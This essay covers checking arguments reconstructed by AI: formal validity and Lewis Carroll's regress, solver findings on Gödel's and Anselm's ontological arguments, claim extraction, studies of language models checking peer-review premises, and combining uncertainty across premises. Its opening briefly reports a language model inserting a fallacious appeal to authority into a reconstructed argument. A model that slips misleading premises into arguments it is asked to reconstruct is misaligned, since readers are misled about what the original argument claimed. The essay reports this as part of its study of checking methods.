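In Arguinas, a language model planted a fallacy in an argument against mandatory vaccination by appealing to the authority of the immunologist Anthony Fauci. The premise added in the reconstruction is that if Fauci states that a free society cannot force people into medical procedures, then mandatory vaccination policies should be rejected. A solver won't flag this premise, but a person who reads it will see the problem at once. The main benefit of making an argument valid is that it turns the weak step into a sentence that someone can deny. That benefit disappears when the added premise is empty. For example, one of AAR's reconstructions includes the premise that if a paper fails to provide insights on key questions, then it lacks insights on key questions.

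Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) explores what happens when someone keeps adding such premises. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He asks why he must also accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles gets him to grant a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion is true. The Tortoise still does not accept the conclusion. Apparently he needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion is true, and so on forever.

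Philosophers commonly take the story to show that a rule of inference works differently from a premise. At some point a reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and adding more premises can't replace that step. Solvers avoid the regress because programmers build the rules in. People arguing with each other can still fall into a version of it. Someone who doubts that P1 and P2 support the conclusion about the pause will probably doubt P3 for the same reason. Replying "but if P1, P2 and P3 are true, the conclusion is true" would not help, because the argument is already valid. It is better to give the connecting premise content that people can investigate, such as P3's comparison of an added danger with a gain from research.

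### Two objections that logic cannot separate

The argument about Aunt Dahlia from the first section is a good test of how far a solver can help. Let *m* stand for "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline", and B(*p*) for "Aunt Dahlia believes *p*":

- Premise 1: B(*m*)
- Premise 2: For every statement *p*, B(*p*) → *p*
- Conclusion: *m*

Premise 2 covers every statement, so it covers *m*, which gives B(*m*) → *m*. With premise 1, *m* follows. The argument is valid.

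The position also claims that both premises are purely descriptive, so that the argument gets from "is" to "ought". Both objections described earlier are directed at this claim and leave the argument's validity unchallenged. The bad objection is that premise 1 contains an "ought", and the good one is that premise 2 does. Cooper and colleagues' three expert raters agreed that both objections target the central issue. They rated how well each attack succeeds, giving the bad objection 0, 0 and 0.1 and the good one 1 every time. A solver would return "valid" for Dahlia's argument in both cases, so its result can't distinguish the good objection from the bad one.

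It doesn't help to formalize the objections themselves, since both come out valid:

- Bad objection: Premise 1 contains an "ought". Any claim that contains an "ought" is normative. So premise 1 is normative.
- Good objection: Premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Any claim that implies this is normative. So premise 2 is normative.

The objections differ in their middle sentences. One is that any claim containing an "ought" is normative, which is false because historians often report moral views without endorsing them. Similarly, asserting B(*m*) does not amount to asserting *m*, even though the formula contains *m*. The good objection's middle sentence is much more plausible, but it is still a philosophical claim about what makes something normative, and defending it takes more philosophy. Someone might reply that nobody can learn what to do from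 premise 2 alone, since Dahlia might have no moral beliefs, and that the "ought" appears only when the premises are combined.

Claude Opus 4, which gave the bad objection 0.9, noted in its written reasoning that premise 1 describes a belief and is "grammatically descriptive". The objection fails for that reason, but the model then decided that the premise "smuggles in normative content" and rated the objection as fully correct. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models reason more carefully and prevented some of these mistakes.

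### Gödel's contradictory axioms

In philosophy, formalization has achieved the most with arguments that their authors meant as proofs. The best-known case is the logician Kurt Gödel's argument that God exists. Gödel takes "positive" property as a basic notion and calls a being God-like if it has every positive property. His axioms include that for any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both; that whatever a positive property necessarily entails is also positive; and that necessary existence is positive. He argues from these axioms that a God-like being is possible, and then that one necessarily exists.

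Gödel's ontological argument became widely known in the early 1970s. In 2013 the theorem prover Leo-II, a program that searches for proofs, found that his axioms contradict each other, which nobody had noticed in four decades. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that understanding and verifying the program's refutation was slow work.

The problem comes from Gödel's definition of an essence as a property that entails everything else about a thing. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so it trivially entails every property and is an essence of everything. Gödel also defines necessary existence to mean that all of a thing's essences must have instances. So if anything existed necessarily, something would have to be different from itself, which is impossible. But the axioms imply that something could exist necessarily.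 A variant by the logician Dana Scott avoids the contradiction by requiring that a thing have its own essence, although nobody knew at the time that this fixed an inconsistency.

This case shows a weakness in validity tests. Contradictory premises imply every statement, so Gödel's original axioms imply both that God exists and that God does not, and a solver would classify both arguments as valid. Checkers should therefore also test whether the premises can all be true together. A solver can do this easily, but GAAR's stages do not include it. The premises of the pause objection pass this test, because they are all true when all four letters are true.

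Scott's version is consistent, but it implies that everything true is necessarily true, a strange result that philosophers call *modal collapse*. For example, if it is raining in Paris today, it could not have been dry. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel derived this result by hand in the 1980s, and provers later confirmed it. *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) presents a shorter argument that avoids the collapse.

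A dispute in 2026 concerned what causes this collapse. The logicians Odifreddi and Gomes argued that it is unavoidable whenever the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God. Roughly, this means that either a property or its opposite is positive, but never both, that any property implied by positive properties together is also positive, and that the positive properties are exactly those God has. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, refutes this with a model containing two possible worlds, or complete ways things could be, and one individual, who exists in both. It rains in only one of the worlds. In each world, the positive properties are exactly those the individual has there. The individual is therefore God-like in both worlds, so a God-like being exists necessarily, while rain remains possible but not necessary.

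Benzmüller traces the collapse to a different axiom, that positive properties are necessarily positive. If it is raining in one possible world, everything there has the property of "being such that it is raining", so that property is positive there. If it must also be positive in every other possible world, it must be raining in all of them. The same reasoning works for any truth. Benzmüller had help from Anthropic's Claude with the formalization, and Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, accepted the model and the proof about the cause of the collapse.

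The formal proofs did not settle the whole dispute. Benzmüller concedes that if "the ultrafilter" means a single collection of properties that is the same in every world, Odifreddi and Gomes are right about Gödel's version. They then disagree only about whether to count that sameness as part of the ultrafilter's structure. The formal work also doesn't settle whether collapse is a defect, since Gödel himself may not have minded it, or whether anyone has independent reason to believe that a God-like being is possible. In the tiny model, the "God-like being" is the only thing that exists, so the formal definition does not guarantee anything that most believers would recognize as God.

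A prover's failure to find a proof can also mislead. In its basic form, Gödel's first axiom is that any two positive properties combine into a positive one. From this form, provers could not derive that a God-like being is possible, and a program that searches for counterexamples found none. The statement doesn't follow from the basic axiom, although Odifreddi and Gomes described the result as a failure of the provers. The program found no counterexample because it searched only finite cases, and every counterexample is infinite. Benzmüller constructed one. Gödel's own footnote extends the axiom to any number of properties, and with that extension the possibility can be proved. A checker who gets neither a proof nor a counterexample should therefore treat the question as open.

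### Anselm with a single premise

The medieval philosopher Anselm described God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. In 1991 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta formalized his argument with three premises:

- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
- If that thing does not exist, something greater than it is conceivable.

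Twenty years later, Oppenheimer and Zalta gave the argument to the theorem prover Prover9. In *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), they reported that the third premise alone was enough to prove the conclusion.

The argument doesn't need a separate second premise because of how their logic treats the word "the". A simple statement about "the greatest conceivable thing" can be true only if there is exactly one such thing. Suppose the greatest conceivable thing does not exist. By the third premise, something conceivable is then greater than it. That statement can be true only if there is a greatest conceivable thing, which the second premise was there to establish. This doesn't yet show that the thing exists, because Anselm distinguishes being conceivable from existing. But nothing conceivable can be greater than the greatest conceivable thing, so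 the supposition leads to a contradiction. The argument still relies on the content of the second premise, which now comes from the third premise and the rules for "the".

In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), Oppenheimer and Zalta explain that their input to Prover9 was not entirely faithful to their own 1991 argument. Prover9 has no symbol for "the", so they had to find a substitute. They used the same formula for two claims that should have been distinct, which made the proof too easy. With a better translation, Prover9 needs all three premises. The one-premise argument is still valid, but it is not the proof that the program had found. The philosopher Paweł Garbacz had pointed out some of these problems in 2012.

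Oppenheimer and Zalta had hoped that a single premise would make it easier to focus on whether the argument is sound. A critic does now know which premise to examine, but Prover9 cannot determine whether that premise is true. A proof from fewer premises can also be a worse argument if only people who already accept the conclusion would grant the remaining premise.

### What makes a translation adequate

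A language model can mistranslate someone else's argument, since even specialists can mistranslate a short argument of their own. Philosophers of logic have proposed criteria for a good formalization. Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda, for example, ask that a formula be *reliable*, so that it does not make bad arguments valid, and *ambitious*, so that it makes as many good arguments as possible valid. They also favor formulas that follow the structure of the original sentence and are no more complicated than necessary.

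The formalization at the start of this section is flawed by the first of these criteria. In propositional logic, "if A then R" is true whenever A is false. So if the country never pauses, the claims that a pause would make catastrophe more likely and that it would make catastrophe less likely are both true. A solver would find no conflict between the objection and the premise it attacks, although anyone who understands the debate can see one.

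Other logics interpret "if the country paused" as being about what would happen in that case, and in those logics the two claims do conflict. But there, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" do not always imply "if A, then C". For example, if careless foreign developers usually overtake others by taking reckless shortcuts, P3 might be true of the usual case but false when they overtake slowly and only because one country paused. The argument is valid only if P3 covers overtaking that results from the pause. The clause about the research gained suggests that it does, and a good translation should make this explicit.

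Applying these criteria takes judgment because they depend on knowing which ordinary arguments are good, which is often what the formalization was supposed to help decide. In practice, people change the formula when its result seems clearly wrong, and sometimes change their minds about the argument when the formula seems clearly right.

Benzmüller's reply to Odifreddi and Gomes discusses their claim that two of Gödel's axioms imply that properties with the same instances are either both positive or both not. "The same instances" could mean the same in every possible world or only in this one. For example, the tallest person in a room may also be the oldest in this world but not in another. The claim follows from the axioms on the first reading but has a counterexample on the second. Odifreddi and Gomes need only the first reading, so the counterexample doesn't affect their proof, but someone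 who chose the second when translating the claim into formal logic would have reported an error in the proof.

The logical language also limits how an argument can be translated. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) describes how philosophers using Prover9 have to write unnatural formulas. Even "if something is necessarily true, then it is true" requires treating statements and possible worlds as objects and adding a special symbol for truth at a world. Philosophical claims that express more need more complicated formulas, which make the proofs harder for people to understand. More expressive systems such as Isabelle reduce this problem.

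Translating from one formal language to another is much easier to check than translating from English. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, translated thirty files of definitions and proofs from the proof assistant Isabelle to another, Lean. A program compared 548 pairs of statements and found every pair identical. When Benzmüller deliberately altered some of the Lean files, the program detected changes as small as a moved parenthesis. No such program exists for English, because an English sentence has no official formula to compare with. GAAR uses a language model as the judge instead, and philosophers found the errors in the Anselm translation by reading it closely.

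## Checking the factual premises

A solver can confirm that the pause objection's conclusion follows from P1, P2 and P3, but not that any of them is true. To check a factual premise, someone has to write it so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the argument, choose a source that could settle it, give a verdict, and record what the source leaves open.

### Cutting a claim out of its context

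P2 in the reconstruction, "those developers are less careful", can't be checked because it doesn't say who the developers are or whom they are being compared with. *TriQua* (2026) presents a test for such gaps, in which a language model reads only the extracted claim and looks for words like "they" or "this" that refer to something outside it. P2 fails because of "those". A version that passes is "foreign developers of frontier AI will be less careful about safety than this country's labs at the time they overtake them".

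Some claims look complete but lose context when extracted from a text. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a claim that John Smith supports government regulation, taken from a text about regulation in one field. A fact-checker might find that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare and judge the claim false, even though the original sentence was accurate. Under the paper's proposed test, the omission is harmless if adding the missing context doesn't change the verdict.

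Shortening a premise in an objection can easily change what it claims. Suppose the AI had written that several commentators expect foreign developers to ignore a pause. A checker who shortens this to "foreign developers will ignore a pause" has turned a claim about commentators into a forecast. In *Beyond Final Outcomes* (2026), the instructions for splitting text tell the model to keep the speaker and any condition, date, quantity, negation or expression of doubt that affects the meaning. "Officials said P" then counts as support for the claim that officials said P, not for P itself. P1 includes the condition "if the country pauses". Without it, P1 becomes a forecast that foreign developers will overtake anyway, which would weaken the objection because the pause would then make less difference.

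Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors, and estimates of their effect vary. *VetScore* (2026) reports a manual check of 120 passages that a system for checking veterinary answers had split into claims. Eleven had problems, and in five the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting them barely changed the final scores. *DnDScore* (2024) reports a larger effect: restoring context after splitting raised the factuality score by almost 13%, although the number of subclaims stayed the same. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, but the change means that a verdict can depend on how a claim is split.

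Subclaims also have no agreed size. *Molecular Facts* (2024) mentions an athlete who was a medalist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. That description could count as one claim or as three, about the medal, the event and the year. The average number of subclaims per biography ranges from 20 to 33 across methods, so the share of true subclaims in a text depends partly on the method.

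*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. It also discusses claims that are true but misleading because readers infer more than the words support. For example, "foreign developers have not signed the safety pledge" could be true only because nobody asked them to sign. A checker would mark the claim as true even though it misleads readers.

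### Choosing a source and a verdict

The checker can settle claims about what a position contains by reading its text. If the AI had objected that the pause proposal never explains what researchers would do for two years, reading the proposal would be enough. Claims about the world need published evidence, and some need an expert who knows what is normal in the field.

Checking a premise against the wrong source can produce a wrong verdict. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan et al., 2026) presents a system that checks reviewers' comments on scientific papers. A language model rewrites each comment as a few premises without seeing the paper, and a cheaper model then checks each premise. Some premises concern the paper, while others rely on general knowledge, such as the claim that a certain method is a standard point of comparison. The system was less accurate when it checked every premise against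 the paper, because it gave low scores to true claims that there was no reason to include in the paper.

The wording of the question matters for a similar reason. A paper can fail to support a premise without contradicting it. On reviews of natural science papers, Song and colleagues raised the model's AUROC from 63.3 to 67.5 by having it look for contradictions instead of support. AUROC is the percent chance that a randomly chosen faulty comment gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 50 and perfect sorting gives 100.

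A checker therefore needs a verdict for claims that the source leaves open. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported and not determined. It applies them to 800 claims from reviews of papers submitted to two AI conferences. Of these claims, 359 were "not determined" when checked against the submitted paper alone, but only 84 were when checked against the discussion between authors and reviewers. An open verdict often means only that the checker should try another source. However, the discussion mostly records what the authors admitted or disputed, and authors have an interest in the outcome.

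A language model sorted the same claims into 444 objective and 356 subjective ones. The two models that assigned the verdicts needed a human to break a tie slightly more often on objective claims (41.4%) than on subjective ones (38.2%), although one might expect objective claims to be easier.

Looking up sources helps most when the model doesn't already know the field. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested twelve AI reviewing systems on 30 recent papers with 357 planted errors. One system, which retrieves the cited papers, was better than the others at finding false citations in astrophysics. In machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better, it had no clear advantage over the best plain language model.

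### ReviewScore's test on real objections

ReviewScore, the study of conference reviews from the previous section, is the closest direct test of this procedure on objections. Before the main study, Ryu, Jang and colleagues had three graduate students independently rate the reviews of ten papers. If one student thought a comment was unclear, out of scope or about a minor detail, the other two usually disagreed. But at least two of them usually noticed when a comment misunderstood the paper or asked a question that the paper already answered, so the researchers focused on these more factual faults.

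For the main study, 15 graduate students in AI annotated reviews of 40 papers submitted to the conference ICLR, with three students per paper. The main study and a pilot study of five more papers produced 657 review points. Of these, 143 were questions, 92 were claims without reasons, and 422 were arguments, which the reconstruction engine split into premises. The students judged 1,748 premises.

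For each premise, the raters first chose a source: the submitted paper, their own knowledge, or another paper mentioned in the premise. They then rated the premise from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), with 3 for no verdict, and noted whether it was trivial. They could search the web and read the authors' replies. If a reconstruction wasn't faithful enough to the reviewer's comment, they skipped its premises. The final score for each item was the median of the three ratings.

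By this standard, reviewers based 15.2% of the weaknesses they alleged on false premises, and the answers to 26.4% of their questions were already in the papers under review. The reviewers were people, mostly experts in the field, so such errors are not unique to AI.

The students often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the median agreement across the five groups was 0.30. For arguments it was 0.15, and two groups agreed slightly less than chance. Most of the disagreement came from students whose own research was furthest from the papers. Their ratings still went into the answer key for the models, so even a perfect checker would not have matched it completely.

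Eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then rated the same review points. F1, the usual measure for this task, combines the share of faulty points that a checker catches with the share of its flagged points that are faulty. It runs from 0 to 1, and the models scored between 0.37 and 0.45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored highest, caught 62% of the faulty points, but only 35% of the points it flagged were faulty. On average, the models flagged 31% of all points, compared with 18% for the students.

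Some of the false alarms were pedantic. One premise described a method as using the prompt "let's do this step by step". All three students rated it definitely true, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated it probably false because the exact wording was "let's *think* step by step". Claude was right about the wording, but the reviewer's argument didn't depend on the verb. A checker who finds an error in a premise should also consider whether the argument still holds once the error is corrected.

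Seeing the authors' replies to the reviews raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.37 to 0.45. Someone checking an AI's objection could likewise ask a defender of the position to reply before judging the objection. However, a confident but mistaken reply could mislead the checker.

### Bare claims and value judgments

The models did worst on bare claims. Their F1 scores there ranged from 0 to 0.23, but these scores mean very little because the students had found only about five faulty claims. Agreement with the students' ratings on the full five-point scale is a better measure, since every claim counts toward it. Here 0 is again chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored 0 to 0.17 on claims, 0.11 to 0.38 on arguments, and 0.23 to 0.39 on questions, so their weakness on bare claims looks real.

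One of these claims was that a paper's experimental findings were "somewhat trivial". The students gave it 3, 4 and 4. Two Claude models each gave it 2 and listed things in the paper that they considered new. The disagreement is about how surprising a result must be to count as more than trivial, which no passage in the paper could settle. Ryu and colleagues attribute 36% of the disagreements about claims to value judgments like this one or to a lack of supporting reasons.

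Surprisingly, the students agreed with each other more on bare claims than on arguments. Graduate students in the same field may share a sense of what is trivial that the models lack. Such a shared standard should not be treated as a fact about the paper, and people with different backgrounds may not share one in a debate about pausing AI.

### Judging objections whole or premise by premise

Ryu and colleagues also had the models judge each argument as a whole, and concluded that checking premises is more reliable. GPT-5's F1 was 0.24 when it judged whole arguments and 0.43 when it rated the premises and the researchers combined its ratings.

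But the two scores use different answer keys. The score for whole arguments uses the students' overall ratings. The premise-based score uses their ratings of the premises and counts an argument as faulty if even one premise is false, which makes faults much more common. In the version of the data that Song and colleagues used, 16 of 296 arguments are faulty by the overall ratings, compared with 46 of 216 by the premise ratings.

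F1 tends to rise when faults become more common, even if the checker gets no better. A checker who catches 60% of faulty arguments and wrongly flags 20% of good ones would have an F1 of 0.24 with 16 faults in 296 arguments, because the 56 false alarms would far outnumber the nine or ten faults caught. With 46 faults in 216 arguments, the same checker would have an F1 of 0.51, a larger increase than GPT-5's. The published comparison therefore doesn't show that splitting an objection helps. The other published measure of agreement also rose, from 0.22 to 0.33 for GPT-5, but that comparison involved the same change of answer key.

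A fair test would score both methods against the same answer key, using a measure that doesn't depend on how common faults are, such as AUROC. Song and colleagues report AUROC for GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, and for Jev, a much cheaper model that only estimates the probability that a statement is true. GPT-5.5 wrote the premises in every case.

| Comments and answer key | Who judged | Judged whole | Judged by premises |
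|---|---|---|---|
| 216 arguments from ReviewScore, premise ratings | GPT-5.5 whole, Jev by premises | 66.9 | 68.7 |
| 296 arguments from ReviewScore, overall ratings | GPT-5.5 whole, Jev by premises | 81.5 | 59.9 |
| 6,466 comments on language-processing papers | GPT-5.5 both times | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| The same 6,466 comments | Jev both times | 49.9 | 63.0 |

The difference in the first row is far too small to be meaningful with so few arguments. The third row is the cleanest comparison because the same model did both jobs. Splitting gave that model no advantage. Jev improved from guessing to about the level of GPT-5.5. Splitting seems to help a checker that can't otherwise work out what a comment claims, and a strong model can already do that.

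In the second row, judging the arguments whole worked much better. There are only 16 faults, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the result makes sense because the students' overall ratings also covered matters, such as whether a complaint was reasonable, that may not appear in any single premise.

Earlier research on fact-checking also gave mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting claims made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) helps explain why. Splitting improved the verdicts when each subclaim came with its own evidence. When every subclaim came with the same evidence, splitting had no effect on one collection of claims and made the results worse on another. A checker who uses one general article about the AI race to judge P1, P2 and P3 should therefore expect little benefit from separating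 them. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), which covers numerical claims, splitting made the results worse because some of the smaller questions strayed into side issues.

The splitting step also introduces errors. Song and colleagues traced 85 cases in which their system had flagged a correct comment, and in 40 of them the model had written the premises badly. Usually it had added something the reviewer didn't claim, or made a premise refer to the wrong thing. One comment apparently described the evidence in a different paper. The model changed "paper" to "the paper", which made two accurate statements false.

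Still, the two methods make different mistakes, so both are worth using. When GPT-5.5 was given all the comments in a review together, it scored 67.8 judging them whole, and the premise-based system scored 69.0. Averaging their rankings gave 71.5, the best result in the study. The premises also help a person choose which comments to check. Someone who read the three comments per paper that the premise-based system ranked most suspicious would find a fault in 40% of the papers that had one, compared with 29% for whole judgments.

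These scores are low for a 2026 model, partly because some labels in the answer key are questionable. Of 79 faulty comments that the system missed, 24 had labels that the researchers themselves doubted. GPT-5.5 did much better when it was given one clearly written premise from ReviewScore at a time, scoring about 81 both on premises about the paper and on premises about general knowledge. Much of the difficulty apparently lies in working out exactly what an objection claims, which a good reconstruction makes clear before the checking starts.

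### Premises about the future

P1 is a forecast, so no document can show that it is true. Forecasts with a near deadline are the easiest to check. For example, "A foreign developer will have the top score on a named test by next December" will prove clearly true or false, and until then forecasters can give it a probability. In a comparison on the forecasting platform Metaculus in summer 2026, the best AI forecasters came close to a team of professionals, so a checker can now get a fairly good probability for a short-range premise with little effort.

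That result comes from questions that resolved within months. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050, since nobody has been able to grade many forecasts that far ahead, and the conditions that made those questions predictable may not last.

P1 also depends on a pause that may never happen. Even if the country pauses and foreign developers overtake it, nobody will know for certain whether they would have done so anyway.

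Forecasters can still give a probability for "foreign developers overtake within two years, if the country pauses", but it may not answer the checker's question. Suppose the country would pause only after a serious AI accident, and the same accident would frighten foreign governments into pausing too. Forecasters should then give a low probability of being overtaken, but because of the accident and not because of any effect of the pause. That probability would not show that a pause *today*, without an accident, is safe from foreign competition.

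P1 can be split into two questions, one easier to check than the other. The current gap between foreign and domestic models can be measured, at least roughly, but how that gap would change during a pause is harder to determine. Suppose foreign developers are nine months behind when a two-year pause begins. If they keep up their pace, they draw level after nine months and lead by fifteen months when the pause ends. But they may have been moving fast partly because they could learn from the leader's new models. If they slow to a third of their earlier pace without those models, they need 27 months to close the gap, and the pause ends first. Both cases start with the same gap, so whether P1 holds depends on how much foreign developers would slow down, which nobody has observed.

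Past episodes offer some evidence about P1. For instance, a checker could look at how quickly foreign developers improved when the leading labs published less or restricted access to their models. That would not settle P1, but it could show whether a slowdown to a third of the usual pace is plausible.

### What "less careful" leaves to judge

Part of P2 is an ordinary factual claim about documents and events. A checker can find out whether each developer has published safety rules, tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, allows outsiders to test them, and reports accidents. The table separates the factual parts of P1 and P2 from the rest.

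| Part of the premise | Where to look | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| P1: Foreign developers are only months behind | Test results and release dates | Whether the tests measure the abilities that matter |
| P1: They would not pause too | Official statements, short-range forecasts | How they would respond to an actual pause |
| P1: They would keep up their pace | Past periods with less access to the leader's work | The effect of a full two-year pause |
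| P2: They publish fewer safety tests than domestic labs | The developers' own reports | Tests that they ran but did not publish |
| P2: The difference will remain when they overtake | Trends in their practices, planned laws | How leading the field would change their behavior |
| P2: The difference amounts to being less careful | Expert argument about which practices matter | How much weight each practice deserves |

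The checker has to be careful with missing documents. When a foreign developer has published no safety tests, the claim "they have not published any" is true, but "they do not test their models" is undetermined. Marking the second claim as true would repeat the mistake of treating a lack of support as a contradiction. The result may also depend on which language the checker searched in.

Even complete records would not settle the last row. Suppose domestic labs publish longer safety reports and let more outsiders test their models, while foreign developers wait several months longer before each release. Two checkers could agree on these facts and still disagree about who is less careful, because one gives more weight to openness and the other to waiting before release. A forecaster could not resolve that disagreement either. The checker should record the practices as facts, state the weighting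 behind the "less careful" verdict, and note whether a reasonable change in that weighting would reverse it.

Present practices are also only partial evidence for P2, because P2 concerns the time when foreign developers take the lead. Developers who are behind may cut corners to catch up and become more cautious once they lead, or their government may impose new rules.

P3 requires an estimate of the risk of catastrophe itself, a subject on which even experienced forecasters remain far apart.

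## Combining doubts about several premises

Nothing available now settles P1, P2 or P3, so a checker will usually have only a degree of confidence in each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checker's credences are 0.8 in P1 (foreign developers will overtake), 0.7 in P2 (they will be less careful) and 0.6 in P3 (if less careful developers overtake, catastrophe becomes more likely overall). Each premise is more likely true than false and the argument is valid, but it doesn't follow that the conclusion is more likely true than false.

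### How uncertainty adds up

The *uncertainty* of a claim is the probability that it is false, so P1 has an uncertainty of 0.2. A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false. The conclusion's uncertainty therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one premise is false. That probability can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties, because the sum counts every case in which a premise fails at least once, and counts some cases twice or more. For the pause objection:

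uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.9

The conclusion's probability is therefore at least 0.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this result to the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who published it in 1966, and presents it as the first main result of Ernest Adams's logic for uncertain premises.

If P1 fails in 20 of 100 equally likely scenarios, P2 in 30 and P3 in 40, the probability that all three premises are true depends on how much the failures overlap. If no two premises fail in the same scenario, at least one fails in 90 scenarios, and all three hold in only 10. If the failures overlap as much as possible, P1 and P2 fail only in scenarios where P3 also fails, so all three hold in 60. The probability that all three are true is therefore between 0.1 and 0.6. If the premises are independent, so that learning whether some are true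 doesn't change the probability of the others, it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336.

Each extra premise tends to widen this range. The probability that P1 and P2 are both true is between 0.5 and 0.7, a range 0.2 wide, and adding P3 increases the width to 0.5. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study the same effect in several general forms of argument.

The bound is useful when an argument has only a few premises and each is close to certain. If two premises are each 99% probable, the conclusion must be at least 98% probable. With many premises, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Edgington (1995) shows this in *The Logic of Uncertainty* with a lottery of a million tickets. For each ticket, it is nearly certain that it won't win, but together these claims imply that no ticket will win, which is almost certainly false.

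The bound also depends on the argument being valid. In another of Edgington's examples, someone is 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. They must then be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if they are 90% sure that Mary will beat John at tennis and 80% sure that John will beat Sue, they can consistently have any level of confidence that Mary will beat Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if both premises are true.

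### When the conclusion is true for another reason

The bound is only a minimum for the conclusion's probability. If P1 is false, the AI's argument fails, but a pause could still raise the risk in another way, such as by pushing researchers into secret projects.

To get a credence in the conclusion, the checker also has to estimate how likely the conclusion is if the argument fails. Suppose the premises are independent, so the argument is sound with probability 0.336, and a pause would have a 25% chance of raising the risk if at least one premise were false. The conclusion's probability is then 0.336 + 0.664 × 0.25, or about 0.50. Someone who reported 0.336 as the probability that a pause would raise the risk would be ignoring the chance that it would do so for reasons the AI didn't mention.

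### The probability of an "if" statement

So far we have treated P1 as a single claim with a probability of 0.8. But P1 is an "if" statement, and its probability depends on what "if" means. In propositional logic, A → O is true whenever the country does not pause. If the checker gives a pause a 5% chance, A → O has a probability of at least 95%, and so does the opposite claim, that if the country pauses, foreign developers will *not* overtake.

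The checker's 0.8 must therefore be a *conditional probability*, the probability that foreign developers overtake given that the country pauses. Someone can estimate it by considering only scenarios with a pause and judging the share in which foreign developers overtake. If that share is 80% and a pause has a 5% chance, A → O has a probability of 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. Adams (1965), in *Logic of Conditionals*, questioned the use of the logician's arrow for everyday "if" for this sort of reason.

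One remedy is to assume throughout that the country pauses. All 100 scenarios then include a pause, P1 becomes "foreign developers overtake", and the conclusion becomes "the overall risk goes up". The bound still holds, but P3 also contains an "if", which makes a surprising difference.

In the worst case above, P1 or P2 fails in 50 scenarios. Less careful developers overtake in the other 50, and the risk rises in only 10 of those (20%). The arrow version of P3 still counts as true in 60 scenarios, because it is automatically true in the 50 where less careful developers do not overtake. But a checker who gives P3 a credence of 0.6 almost certainly means that if less careful developers did overtake, there would be a 60% chance that the risk had gone up.

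On that reading, P1 and P2 hold together in 50 to 70 scenarios, and the risk rises in 60% of those, which is 30 to 42 scenarios. The range narrows from 0.1–0.6 to 0.30–0.42 only because the checker has specified what the 0.6 refers to. The product of 0.336 also depends on this reading, because the arrow version of P3 is automatically true whenever P1 or P2 is false and so can't be independent of them.

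Conditional probabilities also remove the need to assume that the premises are independent. The probability that several claims are all true is exactly the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both, and so on. For example, P2 may be more likely if P1 is true, since skipping safety tests is one way to overtake sooner. If the checker raises the credence in P2 to 0.8 given that foreign developers overtake, the product becomes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.384.

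### Four ways to score an objection

Someone ranking dozens of AI-written objections may want one number for each. There are several simple ways to get it from the credences in the premises:

- *Weakest link*: take the lowest credence.
- *All must pass*: accept the objection if every credence reaches a cut-off, such as 0.5.
- *Product*: multiply the credences.
- *Weighted average*: average the credences, with more weight on the premises that matter more.

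The table applies these rules to the pause objection and two other invented objections. Each objection needs all three of its premises, the premises are independent, and the average weights them equally.

| Credences in the premises | Weakest link | All must pass | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 (the pause objection) | 0.60 | Pass | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.45 | 0.45 | Fail | 0.44 | 0.81 |
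| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | Fail | 0 | 0.67 |

The rules rank the first two objections differently. The weakest link and the pass rule rank the pause objection higher, while the product and the average rank the second objection higher. The product is the right rule for estimating how likely it is that all the premises are true. The second objection has one doubtful premise and almost no other problems, while the pause objection has three moderate doubts that together lower the product more.

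The probability that all the premises are true can be no higher than that of the least likely premise. It is that high only when the doubts coincide, for instance because all the premises come from the same report and the main worry is that the report is unreliable. Even when the doubts don't coincide, the least likely premise is a good one to investigate next.

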